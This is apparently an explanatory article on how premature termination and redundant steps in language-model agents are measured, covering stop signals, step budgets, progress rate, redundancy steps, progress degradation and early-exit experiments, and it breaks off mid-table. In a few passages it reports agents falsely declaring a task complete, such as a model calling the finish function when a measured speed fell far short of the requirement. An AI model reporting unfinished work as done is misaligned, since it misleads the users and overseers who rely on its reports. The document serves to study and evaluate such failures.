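# Measuring premature stopping and redundant steps in language-model agents

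## How an agent's run ends, and what success rate leaves out

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a bug in a codebase, changing a customer's phone plan, or steering a simulated robot around a kitchen. Premature termination is when an agent stops before reaching its goal, even though more work would have helped. An agent can also keep acting after further action has become useless, either because it has already reached the goal or because nothing it tries moves the task forward. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, mostly report the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes. The success rate doesn't show either error, so researchers have proposed a few other metrics to measure them.

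### The loop, the step and the budget

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, explains the loop with a small example. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude first requests a test run, and the surrounding software runs the tests and reports three failures. Claude then asks to read the file and its tests, and the software returns their text. In its third output, Claude edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth output reports the fix and contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

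A step is one round of this loop: the model chooses an action and the environment (the codebase, the website, the simulated kitchen) returns an observation. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of steps on one task, from the first action to the end. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, write the choice of action at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *e*ₜ, *u*), with *e*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

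Here *u* is the instruction, *e*ₜ is the history of actions and observations so far, and π is the model. The tilde means the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can have different outcomes.

The formula uses a count of steps, but there is more than one way to count them. Anthropic counts four "turns" in the example above, but the limit a developer can set on turns applies only to the three that used tools. In OpenAI's coding agent, one turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, and can include hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Claude's third output contained two actions, an edit and a test run, which one researcher might log as one step and another as two. Step counts from different agents can be compared only if the steps are counted the same way.

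The step budget is the largest number of steps, or amount of time, that a run may take before the software cuts it off. Lu and colleagues allowed 40 steps. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can also cap messages, tokens, money and clock time. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that such caps are useful because a model can get stuck on a task "with no realistic prospect of completing it". Inspect still scores a run that hits its limit, and nearly always marks it incorrect.

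Success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets the final goal, with no credit for partial work. Lu and colleagues, for instance, count a run as a success when the environment reaches a hidden state that stands for completion. The rate doesn't reflect how the agent reached that state or what it did afterwards.

### What brings a run to an end

Apart from crashes, a run can end in four ways. The agent can end it by declaring the task done or giving up, the environment can detect the goal state and close the run, a separate checker can halt it, or the budget can run out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these in its pseudocode. After every action, the software tests whether the agent has reached the goal. It then hands the task to a human if it finds no progress over the last three steps, and otherwise checks the budget. The default limit is 50 steps.

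The environment can end a run only if someone has written a test for the goal. Benchmark designers write one, but a person who asks an agent to improve a codebase usually has not. Even benchmarks differ in how a run ends. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten earlier benchmarks for embodied agents, which act in simulated physical spaces. Four of them, including ALFRED, give the agent a stop action. In the other six, including the household benchmark ALFWorld, the evaluator ends the run, so the agent may never have to recognise that it has succeeded.

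A checker can be a fixed program, such as a test suite, or another call to a language model. Lu and colleagues asked the agent's own model after every step whether to exit, yes or no. Anthropic offers a similar checker through a command called `/goal`, described in *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. Each time Claude finishes a turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and returns a verdict of "not yet met", "met", or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude goes back to work, so this checker can prolong a run as well as end it. The checker has no tools, so it judges only what the conversation shows and can't run tests that Claude skipped.

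### Who sends the stop signal

In most agent software, the model generates the signal that determines whether a run continues. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed where this signal comes from in seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build agents. The model generates it in thirteen of them. In three others (LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify and Semantic Kernel), the framework's own code decides whether to continue, based on an event, a condition or a counter. The last, CrewAI, documents a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion, and the survey left it unclassified.

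Six of the thirteen frameworks, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, the Claude Agent SDK and LangChain, run the loop until the model produces an output without a tool call, which they treat as the final answer. Three others, including Hugging Face's smolagents, give the model a special tool for finishing. CAMEL and AutoGen look for a set phrase in the model's text, and the last two don't document what form the signal takes. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, and defaults change, so thirteen in seventeen is not an estimate for agents in general. They also read the source code of five runtimes inside deployed products, such as voice agents and home automation, and all five check whether the model called a tool.

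The same model therefore does the work and decides whether it is finished. *VReAct* (2026) traces this to ReAct, the prevailing agent design, in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions. A single model, working from a single prompt, chooses the strategy, picks each action, formats it, and judges whether the result is good enough. That judgement can be wrong. In one run that Wang and colleagues show, the task required a phone connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the function that declares the task done, and the software ended the run.

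Sometimes a run ends with hardly any judgement by the model. Under the no-tool-call rule, any plain-text message ends the run, even, as Bolin notes, a follow-up question to the user. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* reports that models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. Inspect's standard agent therefore ends a run only when the model calls an explicit submit tool. If the model stops calling tools, the agent sends it a message urging it to continue or submit. The same model should stop prematurely less often in Inspect than in a loop without that reminder, so a measured stopping error is partly due to the software around the model.

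Wang and colleagues tried to measure how large this part can be. They ran eight models through twelve scripted two-step tasks, six times each, under several arrangements. When a plain-text message handed control back to a user who had nothing to add, the agents completed 53.8% of runs and stalled in 45.5%. When the software read the state of the task and told the model to carry on while work remained, they completed 81.1%. What the software told the model mattered about as much as who decided that it should resume. The message to carry on also allowed the model to fill in missing details with default values, as the user's message had in the first arrangement. Without that permission, completion under software control was only 40.8%.

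The origin of the signal also affects what we can conclude from a log. Anthropic's software labels a run "success" when the model finishes normally, and has separate error labels for runs that hit a cap on turns or spending. The basic loop doesn't check whether the goal was met, so a run that ended normally but too early would get the same label as a completed one. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, sets the status "finished" whenever the model writes text without a tool call. Its code defines that status as having completed the task, and has another status for agents that are stuck. A count of completions based on these labels will include some premature stops.

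A budget can stop a run without any judgement about the task, so it still works when the other signals fail. Developers sometimes leave it out, and Anthropic's loop has no limit on turns or cost by default. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code for loops without an effective bound and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one of them, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches, so only the model's output can end the loop. The 47 projects are under one per cent of the repositories, but the scan covered only faults visible in the code and excluded agents that repeat themselves without progress inside an effective bound.

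### Goal met or unmet, agent stopped or not

Most of these cases can be sorted by whether the agent had met the goal when the run ended and whether the agent itself ended it.

| | Agent ended the run | Agent did not end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met | Correct stop, though possibly a late one | Failure to stop: the agent overran until the budget cut it off |
| Goal unmet | Premature termination, if useful work remained | Fruitless continuation, if the last steps brought the goal no nearer |

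The right-hand column applies when the budget ended the run. If the environment or a checker ended it as soon as the task succeeded, the agent made no error, and it is unknown whether the agent would have stopped on its own. An agent in the lower left cell may also have reported success, in which case the run contains both a premature stop and a false completion.

Success rate normally counts every run in the top row as a success and every run in the bottom row as a failure. This can hide large differences between models, as Chen and colleagues show with agents that work in simulated houses and must end each run with a report on the state of the task. Two models brought the house into the required state about equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of runs and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 both did this and ended with a correct report in 37.1% of runs, compared with 17.4% for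 InternVL3.5-38B. InternVL3.5-38B therefore failed to report correctly in over half of the runs where it had completed the task.

An agent can be right to stop before reaching its goal. The task may depend on a file that doesn't exist, or may be beyond the agent's ability, and then the sooner it stops the better. Anthropic's checker has an "impossible" verdict for such cases. Lu and colleagues observe that agents often fail to recognise that a goal is too hard or that they are stuck. To call a stop premature, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the run that useful work remained, such as a known solution or another run of the same agent that continued and got further. It is harder to judge whether a task is too hard for a particular agent, because the model samples its actions and a second attempt may succeed where the first failed.

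### Eight runs with the same success rate

The following numbers are invented. Two agents attempt the same four tasks with a limit of 40 steps. The environment doesn't end a run when the agent reaches the goal, and the scorer inspects the final state. A closing message doesn't count as a step. A person can solve task 3 in 25 steps. Task 4 is impossible because the file it refers to doesn't exist.

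| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met the goal at step 12, stopped after step 13 | Met the goal at step 12, stopped after step 30 |
| 2 | Met the goal at step 20, stopped after step 21 | Met the goal at step 20, ran on to step 40 |
| 3 | Goal unmet, declared success after step 6 | Goal unmet, still advancing at step 40 |
| 4 | Goal unmet, gave up after step 9 | Goal unmet, repeated one search until step 40 |
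| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Total steps | 49 | 150 |

Agent A made one stopping error, on task 3, and was right to give up on task 4. Agent B overran by 18 steps on task 1 and by 20 on task 2, and it wasted most of its step budget on task 4. On task 3 it ran out of steps without making an error. An instruction to keep trying might help agent A complete another task, but it would not help agent B and could hurt its performance.

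The step budget also affects the results. With a budget of 25 steps, agent B would use 100 steps instead of 150 and keep its success rate of 50%. With 60, it might finish task 3 and reach 75%, while agent A's results would stay the same. The scoring rule also affects the success rate. If success required the agent to end the run itself, as in Chen and colleagues' stricter score, task 2 would count as a failure for agent B and its rate would fall to 25%. If the environment ended every run at the moment of success, agent B would have no steps of overrun instead of 38, and its trouble with stopping would show only on task 4.

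Agent B's two failures look identical in this kind of record because both reached step 40 without meeting the goal. Telling them apart requires a measure of partial progress, such as the progress rate, which tracks how many of a task's subgoals the agent has reached.

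## Progress rate, redundancy steps and progress degradation

Progress rate (PR) distinguishes agent B's two failures because it would keep rising until the end of task 3 but stay flat for most of task 4. Two other metrics build on PR. Redundancy steps (RS) count the steps an agent takes after it last makes progress, and progress degradation (PD) measures the progress it loses by stopping early. All three metrics require someone to write a list of subgoals for each task.

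### Progress rate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced progress rate for a benchmark of 1,013 environments, including household chores, text adventures, shopping websites and spreadsheets. They split a goal into subgoals. To clean an egg and put it in the microwave, for example, an agent must open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. An agent that has opened the fridge and achieved nothing else has a progress rate of 25%. After step *t*, the rate is

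*PR*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ).

Here *K* is the number of subgoals, *s*ᵢ is the state after step *i*, and *f* is 1 if that state satisfies subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 if it doesn't. The sum divided by *K* is the share of subgoals satisfied after step *i*. PR is the largest share reached so far, so it never falls during a run.

A few steps after the agent opens a fridge, the environment's messages no longer mention that event. The formula therefore gives 75% after three such events only if a subgoal stays satisfied once the agent has reached it.

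Ma and colleagues compare the current state directly with the goal when software can do so, instead of listing subgoals. In block-stacking puzzles, PR is based on the share of the goal's conditions that hold. In spreadsheet tasks, it is based on the share of cells that match a correct sheet, so PR can rise in small increments. In one GPT-4 run, updating a single cell raised it from 47% to 49%.

PR can separate weak models that have similar success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their average progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. PR is also less affected by errors in stopping, so a model can have a good PR even if it stops poorly. Ma and colleagues report that CodeLlama-34b often failed to issue the "finish" action in tasks with tools. It had a higher average PR than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against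 10.0%).

### Redundancy steps and progress degradation

Ma and colleagues also plotted PR against the step number. Most of the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) stopped gaining after about six steps, in runs that could last 30. RS measures the length of that flat stretch at the end of a run. Lu and colleagues, who proposed RS and PD for their experiments on early exit, define it as

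RS = *n*(total) − *n*(subgoal),

where *n*(total) is the number of steps in the run and *n*(subgoal) is the index of the last step that achieved a new subgoal. If the agent reaches no subgoal, every step counts as redundant. If it completes the whole task, Lu and colleagues set RS to zero.

PD compares a run that used early exit with a reference run on the same task that didn't:

PD = max(PR(reference) − PR(exit), 0).

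In an invented task, an agent has four subgoals and a budget of 20 steps. Without early exit, it reaches new subgoals at steps 3, 7 and 12, and no others. Its progress rate (PR) is 75%, and its redundancy steps (RS) are 20 − 12 = 8.

| Run ends after step | PR | RS | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 2 | 50 points |
| 12 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 20 (no early exit) | 75% | 8 | reference run |

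Exiting at step 5 saves 15 steps but loses two subgoals. Exiting at step 12 is ideal, since it wastes no steps and loses no progress. Exiting at step 15 wastes three steps but still saves five and loses no progress.

If the reference run had gone on to reach the fourth subgoal at step 18, the exit at step 15 would still have a PR of 75% and an RS of 3, because both depend only on what happened before the exit. Its PD would now be 25 points. RS would still count steps 13 to 15 as redundant, although in the longer run they led to the goal. If the agent had stopped at step 17, its RS would have been 5, but reaching the fourth subgoal one step later would have brought it to zero. RS counts every step taken after the last subgoal the agent reached before the run ended, so a step counted as redundant can still have been useful.

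### What redundancy steps leave out

RS doesn't measure overrun, because it is zero for every fully successful run. If the environment let the agent in the example continue after reaching the goal at step 18, steps 19 and 20 would be overrun. Plain subtraction would give an RS of 2, but the rule for successful runs sets it to zero. The rule did little harm in Lu and colleagues' experiments, because each run ended when the task was complete or the budget was spent.

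It matters more when the agent has to end the run itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of long desktop computer tasks, Claude Opus 5 occasionally took irrelevant actions, sometimes for over 50 steps, despite completing all its subgoals. RS would be zero for those runs. Termination lag, the number of steps between the first correct result and the end of the run, measures this kind of waste.

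RS also ignores detours between subgoals. The agent in the example took five steps from its second subgoal to its third. Its RS would be 8 whether it needed all five steps or spent three of them opening empty cupboards. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two runs of a phone agent that pass the same milestones, although one goes round a loop on the way. Step ratios, which compare the agent's steps with those of a reference solution, can detect such detours.

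Ignoring detours can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a second agent reaches the same three subgoals by step 5 and then gets stuck until step 20. Its RS is 15, compared with 8 for the first agent, even though the second agent did the same useful work in fewer than half the steps. When two agents use the whole budget and make the same progress, the one that took longer to make it has the lower RS.

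Any rule that makes runs shorter also tends to reduce RS, because RS can't exceed the number of steps in the run. RS doesn't always fall as a run gets shorter, since it grows by one with each unproductive step and returns to zero at each new subgoal. An agent that quits after one step without reaching a subgoal has an RS of 1, which is lower than the RS of 8 for an agent that completed three quarters of the task. A lower RS is therefore evidence of better stopping only if PD is also low.

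### What progress degradation depends on

Lu and colleagues note that PD is meaningful only relative to a reference run, so the choice of reference affects the result. In the version of the example where the agent reaches the goal at step 18, the exit at step 12 has a PD of 25 points if the reference budget is 20 steps. If the budget is 16, the reference run also ends at 75%, and the same exit has a PD of zero. A PD of zero means only that the agent lost no progress it could have made within that budget.

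The reference run also limits how large PD can be. An agent that would have reached only 10% without early exit can lose at most 10 points. PD is easier to interpret when reported with the reference PR, because a 10-point loss is all of this agent's progress but only a ninth of the progress of an agent that would have reached 90%.

The worked example cuts one run short, so the two versions share every step up to the exit. But one of Lu and colleagues' methods puts the permission to exit in the agent's prompt, so the agent may act differently from the first step. PD then includes any effect of the changed prompt. PD also counts losses but ignores gains, so chance differences between runs can raise average PD even if average progress stays the same.

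### Writing the subgoals

Ma and colleagues labelled their subgoals by hand. For ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school-science experiments, a graduate student worked through the tasks and recorded the observations needed to reach each goal. The team then checked its labels in three rounds. In the second round, annotators found errors in 25% of the environments they sampled from Jericho, a collection of text adventures, and in 10% of those from the household benchmark ALFWorld. They found no errors in five of the nine task sets. These figures describe the labels before the team corrected the errors and looked for similar ones elsewhere.

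To compare PR with human judgement, four of the paper's authors rated progress in 60 runs for each of eight tasks as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating correlated with PR at above 0.95 on every task. This is good evidence that PR ranks runs sensibly, although the raters belonged to the team that designed the benchmark and may have shared its idea of what counts as progress.

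That result doesn't automatically apply to RS, because PR depends on how many subgoals the agent reached, while RS depends on when it reached the last one. Suppose the person who labelled the invented task had overlooked the subgoal at step 12. The agent would have reached two of the three listed subgoals, so its PR would fall by about a tenth, from 75% to 67%. Its last recorded advance would be at step 7, so its RS would rise by more than half, from 8 to 13.

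In 2024, Ma and colleagues considered using language models to write the subgoals but found the models weren't accurate enough. Researchers now often let a model write a first draft. For OSWorld-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided the tasks into subgoals, and people inspected and corrected them. The benchmark has 2,814 subgoals across 305 tasks.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) automatically generates milestones as a training signal for agents that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs). Human experts rated these milestones 4.42 out of 5 on average, judging whether the described elements exist, whether the order is workable, and whether the level of detail is appropriate. None of these criteria directly covers missing milestones, the error that would affect RS in the example above.

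### Equal weights

PR gives every subgoal the same weight. Ma and colleagues chose equal weights after rejecting ScienceWorld's own scoring, in which a main sequence of subgoals was enough to earn all 100 points and other subgoals earned very little, for example one point each. Some of those minor subgoals were necessary. To freeze orange juice, an agent first has to get to where the juice is, which earned almost nothing. Under the new labels, entering the kitchen and producing solid orange juice are each worth a fifth of the total.

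Weighting subgoals equally makes early progress visible but doesn't account for the effort each one takes. In the invented task, the first three subgoals took 3, 4 and 5 steps. The fourth took another 6 in one version and couldn't be completed within the budget in the other. PR was 75% at step 12 in both versions, so a checker couldn't have used it to decide whether to let the agent continue.

A given PR can also mean different things in different environments, so an average across environments can mix different scales. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Ma and colleagues average scores from three pages, and the search page gets the score of the best product it lists. Llama2-13b had a PR of 63.5% in WebShop with a success rate of 10.8%. In ALFWorld, its PR was 7.8% and it completed no tasks.

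A high score may also hide a decisive failure. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) scores runs by the share of checklist items they satisfy, but adds a separate yes-or-no score for violations because many satisfied items can hide a fatal one. If an agent fills in nine fields of a bank transfer correctly but gets the account number wrong, a score of 90% overstates how much of the user's task it has done.

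### Deciding when a subgoal is complete

AgentBoard detects labelled subgoals with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. In ALFWorld, for example, one pattern matches the message "You pick up the pencil 1". The environment produces this message, so an agent can't raise its progress rate merely by claiming to hold the pencil. This method works only if the environment reports each relevant change in predictable words, and many programs that agents operate through screenshots do not.

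For such programs, researchers use human or model judges. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 human labels on individual steps of agents' runs. The labels record each step's intended subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The team then had language models try to reproduce the labels and scored them by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally.

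| Label | Best-performing model judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Subgoal feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The completion score somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because the team scored each label only where the judge had the preceding one right. Over whole runs, however, the judge gave the correct final status for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the human figure of 95.6%.

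Completion labels are enough to calculate both PR and RS. Progress labels would also show whether steps 13 to 15 in the example were making progress, which RS does not. Model judges are much less reliable at labeling progress than completion, and human annotators also agreed on it less often. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. A judge could reasonably decide that this step is progress or that it isn't.

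An evaluator can also misjudge whether an agent reached the final goal. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failures when GPT-5.5 attempted 165 web tasks in four set-ups. In each set-up, between 9 and 14 of these runs were actually successes, and correcting them raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some of the rejected answers were correct but in the wrong format. If an evaluator made this mistake at step 18 of the invented task, it would record a PR of 75% instead of 100% and an RS of 8 instead of zero. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it could not find runs that the evaluator had wrongly accepted.

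### Several routes to one goal

A fixed list of subgoals can also undercount progress when a task has more than one solution. In ScienceWorld, an agent could vaporise a liquid with either a stove or a blast furnace. A list that included the stove would give no credit for lighting the furnace. Ma and colleagues solved this by rewording such tasks, so that "vaporize liquid" became "vaporize liquid with a stove". They reworded 36 of the benchmark's ScienceWorld tasks (40%) and 4 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world. Together, these are under 5% of the whole benchmark. Agents can still choose their own actions between subgoals, including detours.

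Lu and colleagues used these reworded tasks, but they suspect that ambiguous subgoals still made progress measurements less consistent in their two game environments. Tasks outside a benchmark can rarely be reworded this way, because a user who wants the liquid vaporised may not care which method the agent uses.

*PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personalised smartphone tasks, instead lists the alternative routes. It represents each task as a graph of small instructions. To choose a restaurant, for instance, an agent may search by keyword, or pick a type of restaurant and then set filters. A language model matches the agent's actions to instructions in the graph. The software then selects the valid route with the most completed instructions and calculates the share of that route the agent completed.

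Nie and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of completion on 25 tasks. They also tested an older kind of score, the share of actions completed along one predefined path. The graph-based score correlated with the human ratings at 0.95, and the fixed-path score at 0.47. Third-party annotators gave the ratings, which makes this a more independent check than AgentBoard's.

However, the test was small and used only one agent's runs. The two scores also differ in more than the number of routes they allow, since one counts instructions and the other individual actions. The 0.47 figure is therefore not an estimate for AgentBoard's progress rate, which fixes the subgoals but leaves the actions between them open. It does show that two plausible measures of partial completion can differ widely on the same runs.

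A checklist that lists alternative routes can still miss valid ones. In a separate check on 100 runs, the language model's matching agreed with human labels 93% of the time, and Nie and colleagues traced 31% of the disagreements to valid routes missing from the checklist.

Another approach is to include only conditions that every successful run must meet. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,080 tasks in Chinese phone apps. To change a profile picture to a random one, the agent must tap "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", but it may reach those buttons by any path. The team checked the conditions against at least five sample runs per task. However, a task may have only a few such conditions. With two, partial progress can only be 50%, and RS would count a long, sensible search for the second button as redundant if the run ended before the agent found it.

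A benchmark can also avoid the problem through its choice of tasks. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents on hacking challenges, with checkpoints taken from public solution write-ups. Each challenge has a single solution path, so the checkpoints can follow it in order.

When a score depends on a particular route, it may stop measuring progress towards the goal. In GraceBench, the phone benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, completion rate is the share of required transitions between screens that an agent makes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the goal in 63.9% of tasks both with detailed instructions and with concise ones, which stated the goal without a step-by-step route. However, its completion rate was 73.9% with detailed instructions and only 62.6% with concise ones.

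With concise instructions, GraceBench's completion rate was lower than its success rate. This can't happen with AgentBoard's progress rate, because every successful run counts as 100% progress. An early-exit study that calculated progress degradation from GraceBench's completion rate could record a loss when the agent had found another way to the goal.

### Progress that the agent later undoes

Because PR uses a running maximum, it still counts subgoals that the agent later reverses. Suppose that, at step 14 of the original example, the agent undoes the subgoal it reached at step 7, perhaps by overwriting a correct entry in a form. Only two subgoals now hold, but PR remains at 75%. RS is still 8, as it would be if the agent had done nothing in those eight steps. Exiting at step 12 would have prevented the damage, but PD for that exit is zero, which doesn't reflect this benefit.

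Gan and colleagues measure the share of subgoals that hold after each step, without taking a running maximum, so in the example their measure falls from 75% to 50% at step 14. They use such falls to identify steps at which an agent left a correct state, overwrote a valid input or backtracked unnecessarily. They also record the first step at which all subgoals hold, so they can tell whether an agent completed the task and then spoiled the result.

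Keeping the maximum is useful, though, because some tasks require an agent to undo its progress temporarily. In one such puzzle, block A must end up on block B, and B on block C. At the start, A is already on B, while B and C stand on the table. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It must take A off B, put B on C, and then put A back on B. The share of conditions that hold goes from 50% to 0%, back to 50%, and then to 100%. Gan and colleagues' formula would show a fall after the first move, even though that move was necessary. With the running maximum, PR stays at 50% until the last move.

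Neither version describes the second move well. An agent that stopped after it would be one move from the goal but would have the same PR as an agent that had done nothing. If the evaluator calculated RS from rises in PR, both moves would count as redundant. To recognise that the agent was on the right path, an evaluator would need to know how many moves remained, which nobody can calculate for most real tasks.

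### Partial credit in other benchmarks

These benchmarks all give partial credit, but they count different things and have different weaknesses.

| Score | What it counts | Who or what decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rate, Ma and colleagues | Largest share of subgoals reached so far | Text patterns, or comparison with the goal state | Doesn't show progress later undone |
| Step-level progress, Gan and colleagues | Share of subgoals that hold after each step | Human reviewers | Falls even when undoing was necessary |
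| Subgoal completion in OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues | Share of subgoals that any step completed | People or a language model | Doesn't show progress later undone |
| Graph-based completion, Nie and colleagues | Share of instructions on the best-matching route | A language model | Misses valid routes absent from the graph |
| Completion rate, Zhang and colleagues | Share of required transitions between screens | Models that review video of each step | Can be low for a successful run |
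| Sub-condition success, Wu and colleagues | Share of conditions met | Rules about interface elements | Coarse when a task has few conditions |
| Checkpoints, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* | Number of checkpoints passed | An evaluator that labels the log | Assumes one solution path |
| Checklist credit, *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* | Share of decidable items satisfied | Tests and a language model | Leaves out items without enough evidence |

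The way a method handles missing evidence can change a score considerably. Suppose a run satisfies three of four requirements, and the log doesn't show whether it satisfied the fourth. Gan and colleagues count a requirement with missing evidence as incomplete, so they would record 75%. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* leaves undecidable items out of the denominator, so it would record 100%. It also reports how much of the checklist the evidence covered. Without that figure, the difference in scores would look like a difference between agents.

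*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends AgentBoard's progress rate to conversations between an agent and a user, and uses a language model to check the agent's work against grading notes. One version of its score takes the best progress over several attempts at the same task. This version shows what an agent can achieve, but it leaves out most premature stops because one good attempt is enough for a high score. Using the best attempt as the reference for PD is still possible, and would usually give a larger PD than a single reference run, because the best of several attempts is at least as good as any one of them.

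To calculate RS from any of these scores, an evaluator also needs to know the step at which the agent earned each item. A total for the finished run, such as a sum of checkpoints, is enough to calculate PD if there is a reference run to compare it with. But the total doesn't show whether the agent passed its last checkpoint on the final step or halfway through the run.

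## What the two metrics found when agents were allowed to exit early

Lu and colleagues used redundancy steps (RS) and progress degradation (PD) to study agents that could stop before using all 40 of their steps. Early exit usually shortened runs, but agents lost anywhere from no measurable progress to most of their progress. PD overstates this loss because it counts ordinary differences between two runs of the same agent as lost progress.

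### Three ways to exit

The experiments used four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), and Mistral with 7 and 24 billion. The 416 tasks came from five environments: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 112 in the grid world BabyAI, 90 in ScienceWorld, 60 planning puzzles written in the language PDDL, and 20 Jericho text adventures. Each model first attempted every task without early exit, to provide the reference runs for PD, and then with each of three exit methods.

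The first method adds an exit instruction to the agent's prompt, which lets the agent end the run by writing "EXIT" in its action. The second leaves the agent's prompt unchanged and uses the yes-or-no checker that runs after every step. The strict version of the checker's prompt lists four reasons to answer yes: the agent is repeating itself, it keeps looking up valid actions without making progress, its thoughts suggest the task is complete, or the task is no longer achievable. The third method combines the two, so the checker flags a possible exit and the agent then confirms it.

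Because the environment ended each run as soon as the agent reached the goal, early exit could not save steps after a success. An agent that exited had either given up or wrongly believed the task was done. A perfect exit rule would have stopped only runs that were going to make no more progress.

### Redundancy before early exit

Without early exit, Llama 70B averaged 31.4 steps on ScienceWorld, and half of them (15.7) came after its last new subgoal. This table gives the average RS and average number of steps for every reference run.

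| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 13.8 of 33.4 | 8.2 of 27.1 | 16.5 of 38.5 | 11.8 of 38.3 | 13.8 of 36.5 |
| Llama 70B | 2.3 of 19.0 | 8.8 of 26.4 | 15.7 of 31.4 | 6.5 of 31.1 | 11.9 of 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.9 of 34.8 | 5.6 of 34.0 | 15.3 of 39.2 | 12.2 of 40.0 | 16.1 of 38.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 5.0 of 25.9 | 7.0 of 25.5 | 16.0 of 36.9 | 7.5 of 37.0 | 19.2 of 37.3 |

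Llama 70B's low RS on ALFWorld mostly reflects its 76.1% success rate, since RS is zero for every completed task. The quarter of runs that failed still used a lot of the steps, half of the total if each lasted the full 40.

One of these baselines seems inconsistent with the definition of RS. Mistral 7B failed 93 of the 112 BabyAI tasks, yet its average RS was only 5.6. A failed run that reached no subgoal should count as 40 redundant steps, so at most 15 runs can have failed that way. The other 78 or more failed runs must each have reached at least one subgoal, although their average progress was under 7%. That would require about fifteen subgoals per task, which seems too many for tasks in a small grid world. The software may have assigned an RS of zero to some runs that made no progress. If so, the published RS figures understate the number of redundant steps, most of all for weak models.

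### A good exit and a premature one

The checker gave both one of the best results in the study and one of the worst.

| | Llama 70B on ALFWorld | Llama 8B on BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 19.0 → 13.4 | 27.1 → 6.6 |
| Redundancy steps | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 1.6 |
| Progress rate | 81.1% → 79.3% | 54.6% → 25.4% |
| Success rate | 76.1% → 70.2% | 41.1% → 16.1% |
| Progress degradation | 8.7 points | 30.5 points |

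Llama 8B did better on redundant steps (RS), which fell by 80% compared with 39% for Llama 70B, but it stopped so early that it lost more than half of its progress. Llama 70B saved almost a third of its steps and lost 1.8 points of progress rate (PR), though the number of tasks it completed fell from 102 to 94.

Lu and colleagues wrote a strict and a modest version of each exit prompt and chose between them for each model after initial experiments. Llama 70B exited too readily under the strict checker, so it got the modest one, while the other three models got the strict one. The difference between the two Llama models' results is therefore partly due to their different prompts.

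The same problem affects their comparison of the two Mistral models. With an exit instruction, Mistral 24B's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 20.9% to 14.9%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be more sensitive to cues in its prompt. However, the larger model also received the strict instruction to exit once further progress was unlikely, while the smaller one received a milder instruction to exit if it believed the task was finished.

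### Were the drops minor?

In their abstract, Lu and colleagues report "only minor drops in agent performance". Their experiments cover four models, three methods and five environments, which gives 60 results to check this claim against. Each cell in the next table shows the average number of steps saved, then the change in PR in percentage points.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
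|---|---|---|---|---|---|
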